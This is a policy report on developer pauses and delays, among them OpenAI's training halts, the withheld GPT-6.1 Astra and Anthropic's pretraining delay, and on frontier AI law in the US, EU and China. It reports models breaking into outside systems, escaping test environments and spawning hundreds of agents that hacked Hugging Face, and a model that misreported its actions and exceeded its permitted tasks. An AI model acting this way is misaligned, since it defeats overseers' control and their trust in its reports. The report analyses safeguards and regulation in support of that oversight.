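The danger Anthropic cited had some outside support. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. Anthropic limited the release, but according to techtrenches.dev, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

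Anthropic did not lose its position for long, if at all. On November 17 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of every other model. Anthropic had a substantial lead in hacking ability that spring, so the case shows that a leader will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it were behind.

### OpenAI's pauses

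OpenAI slowed down after several incidents in which models acted outside their limits. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests.

On August 7 OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next major model, because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

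According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. New monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If monitors raise an alarm about a serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as did the decision about Astra, where OpenAI acted on a danger it could not rule out.

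The restrictions on Astra did not delay its launch for long. On August 18, a significant share of the work on it was still waiting for more secure computing environments, yet GPT-6 Astra had been released by September 11. Either OpenAI had finished the safeguards quickly or it had decided to release the model before all the suspended work resumed. Outsiders had little information to tell which. The Insider, a Russian news outlet citing The Guardian, reported that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to normal.

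OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before ending the pause.

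Some evidence of that work is public. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, which would not have happened if the pause had been invented. But OpenAI did not announce until October 23 that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

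During the pause in training, OpenAI still sold models it had already finished. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the last full week of September.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was better than GPT-6 Astra at long unsupervised tasks, but it was also more deceptive. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), in some tests it misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

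News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 or cancelled it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that the company hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base and considered the decision separate from the pause in training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, perhaps two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have.

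OpenAI had less to lose than the word "cancelled" suggests, since GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and customers were buying it. The announcement also came at a useful time. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when Altman was also speaking at OpenAI's developer conference. Still, OpenAI could have launched the more capable model and corrected the faults in its behaviour later. It instead withheld the model because of those faults and described them publicly, which is a risk-reducing choice under all three versions of the norm.

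Google described a different kind of restraint in October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). It says it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, even though doing so would make the model look better behaved. Penalising a model for openly discussing shortcuts, for example, could teach it to take them without mentioning them. Avoiding such penalties keeps the reasoning useful as a warning sign and probably loses Google little time or revenue. Google's own account is the only evidence outsiders have that it follows this practice.

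### Anthropic's delay and its share listing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. To that end, he announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety and security work was not good enough by then.

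The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and delayed full internal deployment of one advanced model so that staff could test and monitor it better. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei said the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it's unclear from that total how many were serious. Smaller research and training projects continued.

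Techtrenches.dev doubts that any of this amounts to a pause. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. It also decides what counts as capabilities research, which has to wait 14 days, and what counts as safety research, which doesn't. The blog found no provision for checking which projects used a new model in those two weeks.

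The timing adds to that suspicion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19, and published the second essay 11 days later. The new policy on pretraining does not seem to have delayed anything Anthropic had ready to sell that autumn.

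The evidence that the delay took place is stronger than the evidence for its length. In its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. As techtrenches.dev acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. METR had staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 who might have been able to confirm the original schedule, but METR's November 5 report was about how fast AI was improving.

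Anthropic's product launches show that it did not sacrifice revenue in the weeks around its listing, but they don't show that delaying a run from November to January was free. A model has to go through pretraining, further training and testing before anyone can buy it, so the delay would affect sales in 2027. Products on sale in November came from earlier runs. The share price is also inconclusive. Shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day.

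Commercial motives could lie behind OpenAI's pauses too. Siegler mentions the cynical explanations that the companies wanted to keep out competitors, control their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. There is some evidence of a shortage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity. A company in that position loses less by halting a training run, since it may be able to use some of the chips to serve customers. But OpenAI also added monitoring that needs more computing power, which a company short of capacity would be unlikely to do just for show.

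### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was only two to three days, though Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is probably slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can keep improving their methods on smaller projects while the large run waits. A run that starts six weeks late, in January, can use what they have learned since November and may make up much of the lost time.

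The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept to it as AI increasingly automated AI research. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Unlike the pretraining delay, the wait recurs with every new frontier model. Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and also sees value in practising the technique, though he would prefer a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

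Waiting 14 days to use a new model sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can still use the previous model. If each new model makes research 20 percent faster than its predecessor did, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so researchers lose about 2.3 days. Over six generations, they would lose about two weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had assumed that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading the new commitment he revised that figure to 85.

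These estimates measure how much later a danger arrives, but a delay can have other purposes. OpenAI's 11-day pause probably postponed very little, but its agents found ways out of their restricted environments and engineers closed them. Anthropic's six-week delay could likewise be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of its next model, even if that model arrives almost as early as before. That depends on the quality of the security work, which is even harder for outsiders to judge than the dates. But the forecast is a strong reason not to treat the delay as a way to give the rest of society time to prepare.

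### Releases that went ahead

Companies have also cut testing short or published the results late. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced safety testing from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. Two years earlier, GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may speed up tests a computer can run by itself, but it doesn't help much with dangers that people discover by using a model for weeks.

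Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. A company may finish its tests before launch, but reporting them late prevents outsiders from objecting while there is still time to change the decision to release.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is harder to classify, because the company took an expensive precaution but dropped a cheaper one that would have limited its later choices. It activated ASL-3 for the first time with this release. But in 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3, including tests that would warn when a model was getting close. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not set out those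 tests in detail. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old promise and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 had no visible effect on the number of launches. NDTV cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei that ten leading Chinese companies released 16 models that month, and puts the number from the main US developers at 10 to 12 or more. Some of these were variants of existing models, and most of the work must have been done before September, so the figures are poor evidence about whether training had slowed. They do show that developers who publicly favoured slowing down kept releasing finished models, and that a company pausing alone would have faced many competitors.

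### Amodei's reply to the critics

Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In October, responding to criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, he cited the Mythos delay, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and strict filtering of biology questions, which can block legitimate customers. He also cited Anthropic's support for a California safety law and for limits on chip exports.

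In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices in these choices. He thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, in ways the public couldn't always see. Calvin's own list of Anthropic's conduct includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. A company can hold back one model and still do more than almost anyone else to accelerate the field, so its sacrifices don't show that it reduces risk overall.

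Among Amodei's examples, only the Mythos delay comes with even a rough measure of what Anthropic lost by waiting, and that measure is his own. The prospectus gives his general claim some support, because Anthropic warned investors there that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. But companies list many possible harms in a prospectus, and the warning doesn't show how much Anthropic has actually lost through caution.

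## What does the law require today?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever the framework becomes inconvenient. A law could prevent this, but few do. The mildest laws require a developer to publish a safety policy. Stricter ones require it to follow that policy, to hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable, or to get permission before release. One way to compare these laws is to imagine a developer that concludes its own model is too dangerous and releases it anyway.

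| Law | The most it demands | Status in December 2026 | Would it have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary | In force | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 1, 2026 | No, but a fine could follow if the framework ruled the release out |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No |
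| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Don't deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Amended before it took effect | Yes, on paper |
| California's SB 1047 | The same, and don't use such a model internally except to train or test it | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, on paper |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | A company that signed the Code would be breaking it, but the regulator would probably act only after release |
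| US export controls | Get permission for foreign access when the government demands it | In use | Only if the government had intervened |
| China's rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public | In force since 2023 | Only if the model failed the assessment, which is mostly about content |

### Publish a policy and follow it

The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first law of its kind in the United States. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Legislature, these large developers must write, implement and publish a framework for their frontier models that explains how they set capability thresholds and use risk assessments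 when deciding whether to deploy a model.

SB 53 sets no upper limit on those thresholds. A company that promises to stop at a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and one that promises only to think carefully could both comply. But each must do what it promised, because breaking its own framework is a violation. According to the law firm Steptoe, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. The company in the earlier worked example gained about $1.8 billion by releasing immediately instead of testing, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.1% of that gain.

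The company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A law that enforces a company's own promises therefore gives the company a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its implied promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change, but the change reduced what California could hold the company to.

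The imagined developer would face more trouble under SB 53 if it lied. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that privately judged its model too dangerous could not legally call it safe in public. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the developer would find it hard to claim that exemption here. An employee who reported the danger would have legal protection from retaliation, but a contractor would not, because the California Legislature removed contractors from that part of the bill.

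Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't see these summaries, because legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have disclosed internal assessments. The office learns something about models that no customer has used, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt them.

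New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will soon do much the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. From January, developers will have to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, which will give the state a dedicated supervisor that California lacks.

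### The two bans that didn't become law

The RAISE Act originally barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed this prohibition. They also removed a requirement for a yearly independent audit. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson calls the original duties to install safeguards before deployment "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. The version that takes effect in January keeps only the duty to describe risks and the rules on honesty and incident reports.

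California had come close to a similar ban in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from making such a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Under the same condition, the developer could have used the model internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. SB 1047 was therefore better suited to dangers that begin inside the company than New York's original ban, which applied only to deployment.

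SB 1047 would also have imposed larger penalties. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the first fine could have reached $50 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop the release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, even though a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings.

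Either ban would have made the imagined release illegal, and the developer's own assessment would have been the best evidence against the developer. The bans would have been less useful when tests were inconclusive, because the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Such a ban may also discourage staff from writing down their worst fears, unless another rule requires them to do the assessment and show it to somebody.

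### How a company decides under the European Code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers (the Act's term for developers that put models on the market) must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how to judge whether mitigation is sufficient. Those details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and the Commission published in July 2025.

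Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the part that matters here.

The chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out how a signatory decides whether it may go ahead:

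1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of each, using tests, forecasts and scenarios. The estimates may be numbers or ratings such as "moderate".
3. It compares the results with criteria that it wrote in advance. For the compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached.
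4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

A signatory may develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has assessed the risk as acceptable. The glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, so as worded the rule covers training, internal use and release. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must make it acceptable before proceeding. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment.

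The safety margin matters most when the evidence is unclear. It must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for capabilities the tests missed, and for people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets a tier at a 20 percentage point increase in beginners' success in planning a dangerous experiment. Its trial finds that the model raises success by 12 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 22, and the company expects better prompting to add 3 more. On the trial's average result, the model is below the tier. If the margin covers the top of the interval and the expected improvement, the company compares 25 points (22 plus 3) with 20 and treats the tier as reached.

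With a margin of 5 points, however, it compares 17 with 20 and the model passes. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. Even when a model reaches a tier, the company may judge the risk acceptable with the stronger safeguards its framework specifies for that tier.

The Code therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer. The chapter's preamble also names the precautionary principle, but concludes from it only that companies should consider where current trends are leading when they look for risks. The weak point, as with the Seoul commitments, is that each company writes its own criteria. But a signatory to the Code has to justify its criteria to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, which receives the company's framework and its report on each model with no redactions except those required by national security laws.

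The acceptance rule makes no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. A company that relied on marginal risk, as Anthropic's current policy allows, would have to persuade the AI Office that a small addition to a large existing danger is acceptable. That argument is untested. Other companies can also raise the standard, because frameworks must be "state-of-the-art". If one developer finds a better way to test for loss of control, the others may have to match it.

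### Models similar to ones already on the market

Signatories can avoid some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference in the model's behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

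If the model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it and usually doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. Most new frontier models shouldn't qualify, because developers build them to score higher.

The earlier model must be a "safe reference model". It must have either been through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code came out, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Older models can therefore count as safe without having met the Code's standard. A company must also know the reference model's design and safeguards in detail, which it normally does only for its own models. It can't argue that the public already faces the same danger from a rival's closed model.

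A series of small upgrades could still weaken the rule. If each of ten models is 2 percent more capable than the one before, the last is about 20 percent more capable than the first. Each could qualify by comparison with its predecessor, once that predecessor had completed the assessment, and the whole series could go without outside testing. This is limited by the condition that no step materially increase the risk, but the developer judges whether a step meets it, and several small increases can add up to a material one.

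The chapter does accept one version of the marginal risk argument. It exempts models from its security rules if they are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable where the risk is theft, since a thief could download the more capable model instead.

### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office does not approve models before release. A signatory has to send its report by the time the model goes on the market. It may be up to 15 business days late if the office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory promptly supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The imagined developer would have to explain in that report why the risk was acceptable. Whether it lied or admitted breaking the rule, customers might already have the model.

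Since August 2, 2026, the office has had formal powers to respond. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the office can require measures against a systemic risk when its own evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". It may begin with a structured dialogue, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that any commitments the company offers there can become legally binding. If they do, the company could no longer withdraw a voluntary promise of caution at will.

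The fine is large by California's standards but may not be enough on its own. Even if the firm in the worked example were certain to pay, it would need a turnover of $60 billion for a 3 percent fine to cancel the $1.8 billion it gained by skipping the test. The power to take a model off the European market is a stronger threat to a company that sells access to the model than to one that has published the weights.

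So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The Commission prefers informal talks with providers and intends to use its powers where talks are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

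On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In one case, two OpenAI models created more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had received reports of incidents but lacked an overall view and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. OpenAI had already failed to report one incident, in May, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

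The office may also be too small. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, it has about 125 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the safety unit. To assess a company's reasons for proceeding, the office needs people who can find the mistakes in them, and the leading companies employ far more such people.

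### Does the Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

The escapes happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the office can act at that stage. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the law therefore leaves Europeans unprotected from dangerous experiments. The Commission rejects this, and told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A spokesman also said that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

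The text gives both sides some support. The duty to mitigate risk covers risks from a model's development, and the Code tells signatories to stop development if the risk is unacceptable. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. Withdrawal and recall make little sense for a model that was never on sale, though the power to require safeguards fits better. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

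A court may have to decide whether the Commission or the lawmakers are right. If the Commission is right, European law covers all three kinds of decision in the norm: training, internal use and release. On the lawmakers' view, the law could be used against the imagined developer's release of a model but not against its internal use before launch, when the model might do the most to speed up research on its successor.

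### Vetting and forced delay in the United States

The US government has gone furthest towards pre-release checks, but it doesn't require them. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, which Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reprints. The order told several agencies to design a framework under which developers can submit a model for evaluation. A classified test measures how good the model is at hacking. If the model scores above a secret threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer gives the government up to 30 days' access before other selected organisations get it.

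An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days rather than 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or pre-clearance. Developers can decline to take part, and those that participate can release their models after the 30 days regardless of the test results.

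The imagined developer would therefore remain free to proceed. Officials who had seen the results could still warn it or apply pressure in other ways, which might change its decision. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told CBN (*Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*) that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with. This concern is more serious because the order sets no criteria for choosing which organisations get early access. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a pathogen, or that its developer couldn't control, might never qualify.

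Export controls are compulsory, and in 2026 they forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government can therefore interrupt a company's plans for a finished model without a new AI safety law. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages that year, but no federal statute sets a general requirement to do so.

Export controls are meant to keep a technology from foreign adversaries and don't require a model to be safe for the public at home. They can also hinder safety work. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos, because the US government had sharply restricted the model's distribution abroad. An official told AFP that this could happen again. Delaying outside examiners' access to a model may reduce the risk of misuse but increase the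 risk that nobody finds its flaws.

Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to hold back dangerous models, and Trump opposes regulating the industry. His administration has also tried to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. If that happened, the country would lose the published frameworks, the incident reports and the small fines for breaking a promise, but no ban on releasing dangerous models, because neither California nor New York has one.

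### Registration in China

China comes closest to requiring permission for an ordinary release. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company registers with the internet regulator before launching to the public. The accompanying standard is unusually specific, requiring, for example, that the model refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions.

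Most of the risks in that standard concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, and they don't clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights.

Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk is voluntary. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's framework both cover loss of control and AI help with weapons, but neither obliges a company to withhold a model. A Chinese developer that thought its model too dangerous could therefore still release it once it passed the content review, though the state has other ways to stop the company if officials agreed that the model was too dangerous.

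## What would a binding rule of caution say?

In the United States, a developer that cannot tell whether its model is safe may still release it. A law to change that would have to specify which developers and models it covers, which step triggers it, what the developer must show, how strong the evidence must be, who decides, and what happens in the meantime. Lawmakers largely agree on the milder duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US state bills and international rules repeatedly include published safety frameworks and risk assessments. Proposals differ much more on whether anyone can stop a model, which can depend on a detail as small as a missed deadline.

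### Which models, and at which step?

Drafters usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the company, objects that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times more, and that California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶.

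A low computing threshold stays useful for longer, though, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by using 10²⁶ after about two years and 10²⁵ after about four. In the meantime, the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's rules exempt small companies. They would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous, so a drafter might let the regulator add any model that performs as well as those already covered.

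The dangers a rule covers depend on when it applies, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover theft of the model or the dangers of internal use. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, would require a government evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, but outside assessors would review internal use only periodically. In his November essay, Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and wants the government to be able to block either.

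A rule can't require the same evidence at every step. Before training, a developer can supply only forecasts and a list of results that would make it stop. Before internal use it can supply test results, and before release it can add evidence that its safeguards withstand outsiders' attempts to bypass them.

### A number or an argument

Nuclear regulators in the United States and France state part of their standard as a number. According to the Centre for Future Generations, American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. At the American limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one core-damage accident a century on average. Aircraft certification limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight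 hour.

Engineers can work out such figures because they know how often the parts fail. If a cooling pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and so does its backup, both will fail once in 10,000, provided that no single cause disables both. An AI model has no comparable parts. Attackers also look for the weak point in its safeguards and can tell one another when they find it, so the safeguards don't fail at random.

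In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider limits on risk more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the limit on risk.

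Converting a limit on risk into a limit on how much a model may help an attacker depends on guesses, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose a regulator accepts an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a mass-casualty attack. If 1,000 people a year would try to use the model for one, each may have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding with its help. If only ten would try, the limit for each is 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher.

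Britain relies more on safety cases. A nuclear operator there lists the hazards and shows that it has reduced each risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. The regulator judges each plant individually. Safety cases suit AI better because a developer can combine different kinds of evidence. It might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability, or that the model would not misbehave even if it could. As models improve, the first argument stops working, and developers have to rely on the other two, which are harder to support.

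A British inspector also knows a good deal about how reactors fail. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine what a model might do in future, so judging models case by case is bound to fail. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is a serious problem when a developer can build its safety case from whatever evidence looks best. A regulator can reduce the problem by setting the tests and the passing results beforehand, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

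The standard must also specify who has to prove what, since that decides the outcome when tests are inconclusive. Amodei would let the government block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", but that wording doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof.

### When the regulator doesn't answer

Under OpenAI's June plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would have a fixed time to evaluate each covered model. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the plan, points out that this rule would restrain developers least when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead.

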